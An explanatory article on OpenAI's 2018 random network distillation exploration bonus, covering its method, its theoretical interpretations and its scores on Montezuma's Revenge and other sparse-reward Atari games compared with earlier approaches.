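# Random Network Distillation: OpenAI's 2018 Curiosity Bonus and Montezuma's Revenge

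## Why was Montezuma's Revenge so hard for learning agents?

Random network distillation (RND) is an exploration method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method; three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. RND rewards a program for reaching screens on which a trained neural network fails to match the output of a fixed random network. Its best-known result came on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game in which most earlier programs had scored close to zero. A program using RND exceeded the average human score without seeing a human play or reading the game's memory.

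### Learning by trial and error

Researchers call the learning program an agent. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which in an Atari game is the picture on the screen, and chooses an action, such as moving the joystick. The game then returns the next observation and a reward, a number based on the points scored. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations. The policy is now usually a neural network, which training adjusts to raise the return, the sum of the rewards the agent collects.

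Training normally gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. The choice of γ matters a good deal in a slow game. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value, while with γ = 0.999 it keeps about 61%. Reported game scores are undiscounted.

An untrained agent has no information about which actions earn points, so it has to try some at random. Under the common "epsilon-greedy" rule, the agent mostly takes the action it currently rates highest and occasionally takes a random one. If a random action earns a reward, training makes that action more likely. This works when rewards are dense, meaning that random play often earns them. When rewards are sparse, the agent may play for a very long time without earning any points to learn from.

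OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) explains that if the first reward requires a precise sequence of N actions, and a random agent takes each of them with some fixed probability, the expected playing time before it finds the reward grows exponentially with N. To get the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb down a ladder, then a rope, then a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. If, for illustration, a random player had a one in ten chance of completing each of these five stages, it would complete the whole route once in 100,000 attempts on average, and a route twice as long once in ten billion.

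### The game and the early record

The game has three levels of 24 rooms each, arranged in a pyramid. The player starts in the top row and completes a level by reaching a room at the end of the bottom row. Most rooms contain something deadly. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) describes even the first room as demanding, because the player has to collect the key and then backtrack to open one of two doors. Even with perfect play, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart.

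The game also requires planning. The first level contains four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once, and the final room lies behind two doors. A player who opens every door on the way earns points immediately but then lacks the keys to reach the final room. The screen shows how many keys the player holds, but not which doors are open elsewhere, so a single picture does not fully describe the state of the game.

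*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) presented the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned many Atari games from the screen. When OpenAI released RND, it noted that Montezuma's Revenge was the only game on which DQN reached 0% of the average human score of about 4,700 points. The game became a standard test of exploration, and many people came to treat progress on the game as progress on exploration.

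DQN's score of zero must partly reflect a failure to learn from rare successes. According to Burda and colleagues, a purely random agent picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the first room once every few million. An agent that trains for tens of millions of steps will therefore stumble on the key many times. Later agents without any special exploration method, including some that gathered experience from many copies of the game in parallel, reliably reached a mean score of about 2,500. Scale and better learning algorithms thus raised scores from zero to roughly half the human average.

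### Paying the agent for novelty

An exploration bonus is an extra reward that the agent's own learning system generates. The agent then trains on the total

r = e + i,

where e is the extrinsic reward, which comes from the game, and i is the intrinsic reward, or bonus. If i is large in unfamiliar places, the agent has something to learn from long before it scores a point.

The oldest way to measure unfamiliarity is to count visits. When there are few possible states, the learning system can record the number of visits n(s) to each state s and give the agent a bonus of 1/√n(s). The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. It uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent may still be about a state. Some researchers have used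 1/n(s), which shrinks faster, but Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus shrinking that fast can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

Counting visits to each state works poorly when the states are images. Two Atari frames that differ by one pixel are different states, and an agent rarely sees exactly the same frame twice. Nearly every count is therefore zero or one, so the counts can't distinguish a new room from the old room with the skull slightly further to the left.

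Bellemare and colleagues replaced the table with a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each image on the basis of the images it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a frame x before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on it once. For an ordinary count, these two numbers would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where N is the number of visits to x and n is the number of visits to all states. Treating N and n as unknowns and solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

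N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If one more look at a frame raises the density model's estimate of its probability from 1% to 2%, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the estimate rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99, because the model had little left to learn about the frame. Since the model generalises, a frame the agent has never seen can still have a sizeable pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

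The model was crude. It worked on greyscale images of 42 by 42 pixels and predicted each pixel from a few neighbours. In a test on Freeway, a game where a chicken crosses a road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then rose roughly in line with real visits, though it stayed well below the true number. For exploration, the exact count matters less than whether familiar states get higher counts than unfamiliar ones.

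After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, a DQN agent without the bonus had seen two rooms, and the agent with it had seen 15. One run with the bonus consistently reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The averages were lower, at 2,461 points after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* later gave the pseudo-count record as a mean of about 3,700. That figure probably comes from a follow-up paper, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), which lists 3,705.5 for this kind of agent. This is the maximum score during 150 million frames, averaged over three runs, so it is somewhat more favorable than a score at the end of training.

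The follow-up also helps to separate the problem of exploration from the problem of learning. An exploration bonus is short-lived. By the time the agent has learned to return to a new place, the place is no longer new. Standard Q-learning, the method behind DQN, updates each state from the estimated value of the next, so the effect of a reward spreads slowly to earlier states. Ostrovski and colleagues tested the bonus with and without a "Monte Carlo" update, which learns directly from the rewards that followed in the game. In the hardest sparse-reward games, neither the bonus nor the update helped significantly alone, but together they produced rapid progress. They also tried a stronger density model, a neural network called PixelCNN. It did much better than the crude model on several other games but averaged only 2,514 on Montezuma's Revenge, so a better model of the images did not guarantee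 a better score there.

Over the next two years, several other methods matched but did not exceed the pseudo-count results. Burda and colleagues also considered count-like bonuses hard to scale to large numbers of parallel games, the setting where other agents were improving.

### Curiosity as prediction error

A different family of bonuses dispenses with counts. The agent trains a world model, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action, and receives a reward when the prediction is wrong. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, restated this idea from his own earlier work, where he had called it "curiosity and boredom". The agent seeks out situations that its model predicts badly; the model improves on them; the reward dries up, and the agent moves on. In its usual modern form the bonus is

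i = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²,

where s is the current observation, a the action, s′ the next observation and f(s, a) the model's prediction. The double bars denote distance, so the bonus is the squared size of the error. This is forward-dynamics curiosity.

When the input is images, it is hard to choose what to predict. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, applied the method to 14 Atari games and found that a model of raw pixels gave almost the same bonus at nearly every step, so the bonus couldn't guide the agent. They instead compressed each image with a neural network and predicted the compressed version. In Bowling, an agent without the bonus had settled into knocking down six pins per frame. With the bonus, that outcome soon became predictable and the agent tried other release points.

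Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, chose the compressed version more deliberately. Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model will predict the position of every leaf, so pixel error stays high and the agent stays curious about something that has no bearing on it. Their remedy was a second network that looks at two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. That task gives the network no reason to represent leaves. Writing φ(s′) for its description of the next observation and p for the forward model's prediction of that description, the bonus is

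i = (η/2) ‖p − φ(s′)‖²,

with η a constant that sets the scale. An agent with only this bonus, and no reward from the game, got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. The filter has limits, though. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, point out that such agents can still get stuck on events that no model can learn to predict.

### The noisy-TV problem

A coin toss shows why randomness is so attractive to these agents. Score tails as 0 and heads as 1, and let the model guess a number g before each toss. Its average squared error is

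½g² + ½(1 − g)² = (g − ½)² + ¼.

Training can remove the first term by moving the guess to 0.5, but the remaining 0.25 never goes away, however many tosses the model trains on. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore keeps receiving 0.25 per toss, while the reward from every learnable part of the world shrinks. The removable part of the error reflects epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, and the rest reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance.

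An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching a television that shows static, because each pixel is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and OpenAI compared the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine. Rewarding the agent based on visit counts doesn't prevent the problem in principle, since every frame of static is new. Burda and colleagues designed RND's prediction task so that its answer involves no chance.

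Schmidhuber recognized this problem in 1991 and proposed rewarding the agent for improvement in its model's predictions, regardless of the size of the error. A model that has settled on 0.5 for the coin will not improve, so the coin should earn the agent no reward. He tested the idea in a world with 100 states and partly random reactions, where the agent reduced its model's error up to ten times faster than random search did.

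Rewarding model improvement was hard to apply to large neural networks. Measuring improvement accurately would require re-testing the model after each update on everything it has seen, so the total computation would grow with the square of the number of steps. Testing only the latest event takes little computation but is unreliable. If a coin lands heads and the model raises its predicted probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.55, its squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. This looks like progress, although the next toss is as uncertain as before. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and Burda and colleagues also judged such methods computationally demanding and hard to scale. Researchers are still working on the idea. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) again rewards model improvement, and Bhaskara and Wang train a second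 network to estimate the unavoidable error of each event, then subtract it from the bonus.

### Scores that came with help

By the summer of 2018, some agents already scored far above the human average on Montezuma's Revenge. In July, OpenAI reported a score of 74,500 by an agent trained from a single recorded human game. Training began near the end of the recording, where the agent needed only a few correct actions to reach the final score. Once at least 20% of its attempts from that point equalled or beat the human's result, the starting point moved a little earlier, until the agent played from the beginning. Each stage required only a short search, so the total time grew in proportion to the length of the route rather than exponentially. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also trained agents from human play, in one case using YouTube videos.

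The score of 74,500 depended partly on the game being deterministic, meaning that the same actions always produce the same result. To test for memorisation, researchers use sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, here with probability 0.25 at every frame. With sticky actions, the same agent averaged about 10,000 points, still roughly twice the human average.

Other groups gave their agents access to the emulator, the program that runs the game, and built bonuses by hand from its memory, which holds facts such as the player's current room. Without demonstrations, those agents still performed below the average human. Bellemare and colleagues had also read the room number from memory, but they used it only to map where their agent had been and never gave it to the agent.

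RND can claim to be first only if all assisted agents are excluded. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of exploration, because a demonstration shows the agent the route it is supposed to find. OpenAI said of its own July result that starting from demonstration states largely bypasses the exploration problem. With assisted agents included, RND never held the record for the highest score. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI also acknowledged an anonymous conference submission from the same period whose unaided agent had exceeded human performance by a smaller margin.

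## How does random network distillation turn novelty into reward?

RND uses two neural networks, each of which takes a game frame and returns a list of numbers. The target network, f, has random weights that never change. The predictor network, f̂, starts with its own random weights, and training adjusts them so that its output comes closer to the target's. Researchers call this kind of copying distillation. After each action, the agent receives the intrinsic reward

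i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²,

where s′ is the next observation.

The target only needs to output the same numbers whenever it receives the same frame. The numbers are arbitrary and don't describe rooms, keys or skulls. The predictor becomes accurate on frames like those it has trained on and stays inaccurate on others, so its error can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity. The RND predictor receives the next frame itself, so it doesn't have to predict the future as the model in forward-dynamics curiosity does.

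Burda and colleagues usually ran 128 copies of the game in parallel. Each copy played 128 steps under the current policy, giving a batch of 16,384 steps, and the program computed a bonus for each one. It then made four passes over the batch, adjusting the policy to raise the return and the predictor to reduce its error. Because the predictor learned only after the batch was complete, several copies that reached a new room in the same batch could all earn a high bonus there.

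The predictor trains on only a random quarter of this experience. Early experiments used 32 copies of the game, and the researchers expected that more copies would help the policy exploit a bonus before it faded. But training the predictor on four times as much data might have made the bonus fade sooner and cancelled the gain. The researchers therefore kept the amount of predictor training data constant, which meant using about 3% of the experience when they ran 1,024 copies.

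### Does the error track novelty?

Burda and colleagues first tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on sets of images that mixed zeros with one other digit, changing the proportions but not the total number of images. The zeros stood for places the agent had visited often, and the other digit for places it had seldom visited. They then measured the error on new images of that other digit and found that it was lower when the training set contained more examples of the digit. Training therefore reduced the error on similar images, not just the ones in the training set, which is necessary in a game where frames rarely repeat exactly.

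The bonus would vanish everywhere if the predictor learned to match the target on every possible input, including frames from rooms the agent has never entered. Such a predictor exists, since an exact copy of the target would do. Burda and colleagues argued that the MNIST test shows standard gradient-based training does not generalise that far. This is an observation about how networks train in practice, and digits are much simpler than a game. But they also plotted the bonus during an episode of Montezuma's Revenge in which the agent passed through 17 rooms. Many of its spikes coincided with events such as a narrow escape from an enemy, and a large one occurred when the agent picked up a torch for the first time.

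### A game with two states

Suppose a game has only two states, A and B, and the target outputs 0.8 for A and −0.6 for B. The predictor starts at 0 for both, and each visit to a state halves the gap between the predictor's output and the target's output for that state. The agent visits A three times and never visits B.

| Visits to A | Prediction for A | Bonus at A | Bonus at B |
|---|---|---|---|
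| 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

After a single visit, A already yields a smaller reward than B, which gives the agent a reason to try B. A real predictor, however, uses the same weights for all frames, so training on A also changes its prediction for B.

In the top row of the table, both states are equally new, yet A's bonus is almost twice as large, only because the random target happened to return a number further from 0. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) call this flaw "bonus inconsistency" in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*. They also use the term for a mismatch late in training, when the bonuses no longer reflect how often the agent has visited each state.

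### Four sources of error

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction error may be high:

- Too little data: the predictor has trained on few similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty.
- Chance: the correct answer is itself random. This is aleatoric uncertainty.
- An inadequate model: the input lacks necessary information, or no setting of the predictor's weights could produce the right answer.
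- Learning dynamics: suitable weights exist, but training fails to find them.

Prediction error indicates novelty only when it comes from a lack of data, and error that comes from chance produces the noisy-TV problem. RND removes chance as a source of error because the target network always returns the same output for the same input. It also removes error from an inadequate model, because the frame contains everything needed to compute that output and the designers can choose a predictor capable of representing the target. OpenAI did this by giving both networks the same architecture, and concluded that RND was immune to the noisy-TV problem.

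That conclusion was too strong, because OpenAI's announcement listed only three sources of error and left out learning dynamics, which RND does not remove. Some frames may be harder to fit than others, however often the agent visits them. The argument also addresses randomness in the prediction target, but a television showing static makes the frames themselves random, and each new screen of static may be unlike anything in the training data.

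This argument is in some tension with the reply about perfect predictors. To rule out an inadequate model, the designers use a predictor that could copy the target exactly, but an exact copy would erase the bonus. RND therefore depends on training that works well on visited frames and poorly elsewhere.

### Keeping the numbers in range

The target network's weights are frozen, so it can't adapt to the scale of its inputs as most networks can. If the inputs were badly scaled, its output might hardly vary from frame to frame and would carry little information. Before either RND network receives a frame, the program therefore whitens it by subtracting each pixel's running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation, then clips the result to between −5 and 5. A random agent plays briefly before training to supply the initial statistics. The policy network receives four recent frames with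 ordinary pixel values, while the RND networks receive a single whitened frame.

*Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the statistics used for whitening keep changing during training. As a result, the target's output for a given screen drifts even though its weights are fixed, and so does the bonus.

The bonus needs scaling too, because its size differs between games and changes as the predictor learns. The program divides it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. This lets the researchers use the same settings for different games, and it doesn't change the ratio between the bonuses for two states at any moment. The program also clips extrinsic rewards to between −1 and 1, so any reward of one point or more counts the same in training. It then gives extrinsic rewards a weight of 2 and intrinsic rewards a weight of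 1.

According to OpenAI, getting seemingly small details like these right made the difference between an agent that never left the first room and one that could pass the first level.

### Why curiosity continues past "game over"

The agent learns its policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. PPO uses a value function, V, to estimate the return the agent can expect from its current state. If an action leads to a higher return than this estimate, PPO makes that action more likely.

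The return splits into an extrinsic part and an intrinsic part. Burda and colleagues gave the value network two outputs, or value heads, one for each part, and added them:

V = V_E + V_I.

Each reward stream can then have its own settings, such as the discount factor. The standard value is 0.999 for extrinsic rewards and 0.99 for intrinsic ones, so the agent looks much further ahead for points than for novelty. Earlier agents trained on demonstrations also used high discount factors to anticipate distant points.

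The two streams also treat the end of a game differently. The intrinsic return is non-episodic, meaning it continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues explain why using the example of a player called Alice, who is considering a risky manoeuvre to reach a possible secret room. Suppose, for illustration, that the attempt succeeds 20% of the time and leads to novelty worth 10, while failure ends the game. Turning back leads to novelty worth 3. If the intrinsic return stops when the game ends, the attempt is worth only 0.2 × 10 = 2, and Alice turns back. If she can still expect novelty worth 2 after restarting, the attempt is worth 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, and she tries it. The only penalty for dying is then the tedium of replaying familiar parts of the game.

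If the score were treated the same way, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose, and repeat this forever. The extrinsic return is therefore episodic and stops at "game over".

OpenAI once broke this rule by accident when a bug set an array to zero, which made the program treat extrinsic returns as non-episodic. The team noticed only because the extrinsic value function looked "suspiciously periodic". That pattern makes sense if the estimate included early points from the next game, since it would then change in a regular way around each restart. OpenAI reported that RND's performance improved significantly each time the team fixed a bug.

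When both returns were episodic, an agent with one value head did slightly better than an agent with two, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They kept two heads because combining episodic and non-episodic returns requires them.

### What does the error measure?

A common way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to train a deep ensemble, which is a set of networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same data. The networks tend to agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere, so the variance of their answers indicates epistemic uncertainty. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) added a random network that is never trained to each member of the ensemble, to provide uncertainty that does not come from the observed data.

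Burda and colleagues noticed that RND resembles a special case of this method. If the correct answer is zero everywhere, the trainable part of each member has to cancel its random part, which amounts to copying a random network with the sign reversed. Each number in RND's output then corresponds to one ensemble member, and the squared error estimates the ensemble's variance. They offered this as an interpretation and did not prove it for practical networks. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* later showed that uncertainty estimates based on random functions never fall below the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm, and that they shrink to zero as data accumulate.

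Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks, the expected squared RND error at any input is twice the variance of a deep ensemble. The factor of 2 arises because RND starts with two independent random functions, the untrained predictor and the target. If each has a variance of 1 at some input, their difference has a variance of 2, whereas the untrained members of an ensemble have a variance of 1. Training changes the expected squared error and the ensemble variance in the same proportion.

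The paper is inconsistent about how the RND error relates to the ensemble variance. One corollary says the expected error equals the variance, although its proof sketch divides by 2. A later theorem correctly puts a factor of ½ in front of the RND error. The mistake doesn't affect exploration, because the agent rescales its bonus.

The later theorem also shows why RND needs less computation than an ensemble. Half the average squared error of one predictor with K outputs has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. In this idealised setting, a predictor with 512 outputs, the number in the 2019 reimplementation, could replace an ensemble of 513 separately trained networks. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which guides a tree search with an uncertainty estimate, uses RND instead of ensembles for efficiency and keeps the original clipping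 range. To match a Bayesian calculation exactly, Zanger and colleagues had to use a specially constructed target instead of the ordinary random one.

The proof by Zanger and colleagues requires several conditions that no practical agent meets. It assumes infinitely wide networks, in which training barely moves any single weight, so the network keeps treating the same inputs as similar. Real networks learn new features as they train. The proof also assumes that the predictor and target have the same architecture, but the 2019 reimplementation gave its predictor two more layers than its target. Finally, it assumes that training runs to completion on a fixed dataset, using all the data at every tiny step. An RND agent trains in small batches on recent experience, which keeps changing as the policy pursues the bonus. Zanger and colleagues checked their result on networks of finite width and found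 that the mismatch shrank as the networks grew, but they used a fixed set of ten training points and left the case of changing data open.

The theorem assumes complete training, so the error on every training frame is exactly zero, whether the agent has visited it once or a thousand times. In practice, the bonus for a visited frame fades gradually because training is unfinished. The theorem therefore helps to explain the bonus on unvisited frames, but not how quickly the bonus falls with repeated visits.

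Even if RND's bonus perfectly matched an ensemble's uncertainty, that would not guarantee a good measure of novelty. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of ten networks on a synthetic prediction task and found that its uncertainty collapsed in the gaps between clusters of data. The same happened to a model with a standard random prior network, but not to one with a prior built from random cosine waves. They did not test RND, but a similar collapse would leave an agent with little bonus for exploring between two familiar regions.

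### How fast should the bonus fall?

A count-based bonus of 1/√n has a known rate of decline and theoretical guarantees. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that RND has neither, because its decline depends on the details of network training. They compared its bonus with true visit counts in a small grid world shown to the agent as images. After 100,000 steps, the RND bonus was noisy, and for frequently visited states it fell more sharply than 1/√n. It still followed the true counts better than pseudo-counts from PixelCNN, which gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times.

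In the two-state game, ten visits to A would reduce its bonus to less than a millionth, whereas the square-root rule would reduce it to 1/√10, or about 0.32. A rapid decline is a problem mainly when outcomes are random, because the agent may then need many visits to learn what a place is worth. Lobel and colleagues note that the square-root rule is meant to cope with randomness and may not suit a deterministic game.

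Their alternative, the Coin Flip Network, gives each visit to a state a random label of +1 or −1 and trains a network to predict the labels. Its best prediction for a state is the average of that state's labels so far. The square of the average of n such labels has an expected value of 1/n, so the visit count can be estimated from the square of the network's output.

Yang and colleagues built a similar counter into RND. Their distributional RND uses several fixed random targets and trains the predictor on a randomly chosen one each time a state occurs. The predictor's output moves towards the average of the targets. One part of the bonus is the squared distance from that average, and the other uses the remaining deviation to estimate 1/√n for a state seen n times. In a small test, the team evaluated the bonuses using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Before training,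 the divergence from a uniform distribution was 0.038 for RND and 0.007 for distributional RND. After training, the divergence from 1/√n was 0.095 for RND and 0.048 for distributional RND.

Their theoretical explanation for the more even start is weaker than these measurements. They prove that for linear networks with N targets, the expected initial bonus is proportional to 1 + 1/N, so adding targets reduces the difference between two states' expected bonuses. But it reduces both bonuses by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. Because RND rescales its bonuses, the ratio matters to the agent rather than the difference.

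In *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) replaced the set of targets with a single random network and added normally distributed noise to its output at each visit. The bonus is the squared distance between the prediction and the noise-free output. They bound it by the sum of two terms. The first is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of visits. The second is the gap between the current predictor and the best predictor possible after those visits. Setting σ to zero removes the first term and turns the method back into RND, so the bonus on a visited state depends entirely on how far training has progressed.

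## How well did it play, and has the result held up?

Reported scores for RND on Montezuma's Revenge vary. In the main comparison by Burda and colleagues, RND averaged 8,152 points, while PPO without a bonus averaged 2,497 and the human average was 4,753. The higher figures come from larger experiments or a single exceptional game.

| Score | What it measures | Parallel games | Training frames |
|---|---|---|---|
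| 8,152 | Mean in the main comparison | 128 | 1.97 billion |
| 10,070 | Mean of nine larger runs | 1,024 | 16 billion |
| 14,415 | Mean of the best of those nine runs | 1,024 | 16 billion |
| 17,500 | Best single game | 32 | up to 1.6 billion |

The game that scored 17,500 came from the only one of ten runs that found all 24 rooms and passed the first level, which it did once. The nine larger runs had a higher average, but each found only 20 to 22 rooms. OpenAI announced that RND "periodically finds all 24 rooms", which makes the result sound more regular than the evidence suggests.

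Most experiments ran 128 copies of the game in parallel, each for 30,000 stretches of 128 steps, with four frames per step. That comes to 1.97 billion frames, or just over a year of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. Sticky actions were always on. Each playthrough ended after 18,000 frames, or five minutes, if the agent was still alive.

Burda and colleagues don't say how many people produced the human average of 4,753 or how much practice they had. Mnih and colleagues, who did much to establish the custom of comparing Atari agents with people, used a professional games tester with about two hours' practice on each game. If the human average comes from a similar procedure, an agent that beats it has outscored a competent newcomer rather than an expert.

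### What contributed to the score

Agents trained on the bonus alone, without the game score, found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. They also earned points, because reaching new rooms requires picking up keys and opening doors. In the best setting, four of the five runs had a best return of 6,700, which is above the human average. But they didn't score that well consistently, because their training didn't reward points or repeating actions that were no longer novel.

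When the agent also trained on the score, letting the intrinsic return continue past "game over" still increased the number of rooms it found, but the average score hardly changed. Raising the extrinsic discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance. Raising the intrinsic discount factor to 0.999 as well made performance worse, although the same change had done no harm when the agent trained on the bonus alone.

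The researchers also compared a recurrent policy network, which has memory, with one that sees only the last four frames. Memory should help in a game where the screen doesn't show which doors are open elsewhere. With an extrinsic discount factor of 0.99, the recurrent policy did worse, but with 0.999, it did better at every scale.

Running more games in parallel led to higher scores after a similar number of updates. But each update with 1,024 games uses 32 times as many frames as one with 32 games, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of parallel play from the effect of more data. When the researchers continued the 32-game runs to 1.6 billion frames, the mean score reached 7,570, close to the 8,152 from 128 games and 1.97 billion frames. Much of the benefit of more parallel games may therefore come from the extra frames.

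Scores also varied widely between runs with the same settings. Burda and colleagues first averaged five runs of their best setting, then ran ten new ones and got very different results. They suspected that a few early choices, such as going left or right from the first room, determine much of the score and produce many outliers. Differences between versions of their code may also have contributed. They advised other researchers to compare against the later results, which they had reproduced with the released code. Even among the nine large runs, the best run's average score was more than 4,000 points above the group's, so a small difference between methods on this game is weak evidence that one is better.

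To test whether the random target mattered, the team replaced the RND bonus with the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. That agent scored lower than RND but higher than PPO alone. An agent with the same design but a forward-dynamics bonus averaged only 400 points, so the choice of bonus made a large difference.

### Results on the other games

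Burda and colleagues tested RND on five other Atari games with sparse rewards. The table gives mean scores at the end of training, and "previous best" refers to earlier published agents.

| Game | RND | PPO alone | Previous best | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
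| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,813 | 1,188 |

Venture is the clearest success, because PPO alone scored nothing and RND beat the average human. RND also beat the average human on Gravitar, but so did PPO alone, so little of that result is due to the bonus. On Private Eye the bonus helped a great deal, but the agent reached only about an eighth of the human score. The bonus made no useful difference on Solaris.

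On Pitfall!, neither agent found any positive rewards. This was typical at the time because the game's rewards are so sparse. A novelty bonus can lead an agent to new screens, but the agent can't learn to pursue points until it has found some.

### Why the agent rarely finished the first level

To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to pass up the points for opening two of the easier doors and save those keys for the final room. According to Burda and colleagues, the intrinsic reward for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points, and the agent rarely stumbled on this strategy.

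The short horizon for novelty probably contributes to the problem. Suppose the final room is 1,000 steps away and offers a novelty reward of 10. With an intrinsic discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth only about 0.0004 when the agent decides whether to use a key. With 0.999 it would be worth about 3.7, but the higher factor hurt performance overall. The agent also has to discover the final room before its value function can account for what is there.

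Burda and colleagues concluded that RND could handle local exploration, such as finding out what happens when the agent touches an object, but not global exploration, which requires coordinated decisions over a long period.

### Was RND the first to beat the human average?

The anonymous submission in OpenAI's footnote was probably *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2018). An early version appeared within days of OpenAI's announcement, while the paper was under review at the same conference as RND. It reported over 6,600 points without demonstrations or access to the game's memory, which fits OpenAI's description of an agent that beat the human average by less than RND did.

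Choi and colleagues' method first locates the player's character. A network learns to predict from two successive frames which action the agent took between them, which teaches it to focus on the part of the screen that the agent controls. The program then counts the visits, n, to each combination of character position, type of room and points earned so far, and gives the agent a bonus of 1/√n. Including the points gives the agent a reason to revisit a room after picking up a key.

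This agent averaged 6,635 points after 400 million frames, about a fifth as many as RND usually trained on. Its games began with a random number of idle steps and, unlike RND's, apparently had no sticky actions. If this was the submission in the footnote, two groups independently passed the human average at about the same time, RND by the larger margin.

In a later version of the paper, Choi and colleagues tested their bonus under conditions closer to RND's, using PPO, 128 parallel games, sticky actions and two billion frames, and reached 11,618 points. This score is the highest running average during training, while RND's 8,152 was measured at the end, so the comparison somewhat favors Choi's agent. The score also comes from only three runs. Still, a count-based bonus was at least competitive with RND under similar conditions.

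### How much credit does the bonus deserve?

RND differed from earlier agents in its learning algorithm and amount of training as well as its bonus. To isolate the bonus, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, attached several bonuses to the same agent. They used Rainbow, an improved descendant of DQN, and trained it for 200 million frames with sticky actions. Their mean scores on Montezuma's Revenge over five runs were:

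| Exploration method | Score |
|---|---|
| RND | 5,199 |
| Pseudo-counts, original density model | 5,028 |
| Pseudo-counts, PixelCNN | 4,652 |
| Curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues | 2,796 |
| Random noise in the network's weights | 2,435 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 780 |

Bonuses clearly helped on this game, but RND had no meaningful advantage over the 2016 pseudo-counts. With a better learning algorithm, the original pseudo-counts also passed the human average of 4,753, so their 2016 score of about 3,700 understated what the bonus could do.

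The benefit didn't generally carry over to other games. On Gravitar, the epsilon-greedy agent averaged 1,999 and the RND agent 1,246. On Chopper Command, which isn't a hard game to explore, the epsilon-greedy agent scored 12,578 and the RND agent 2,675. RND did better on some other games, but across 60 games the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Ali Taïga and colleagues suspected that researchers had fitted their methods to Montezuma's Revenge by tuning them on it. They retuned RND and the original pseudo-counts on five other games, but the overall conclusion stayed the same.

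They also suggested why a modern agent might need less help. Rainbow stores past experience and replays surprising events more often than ordinary ones, so it can learn from a rare reward without a bonus to send it back to the same place.

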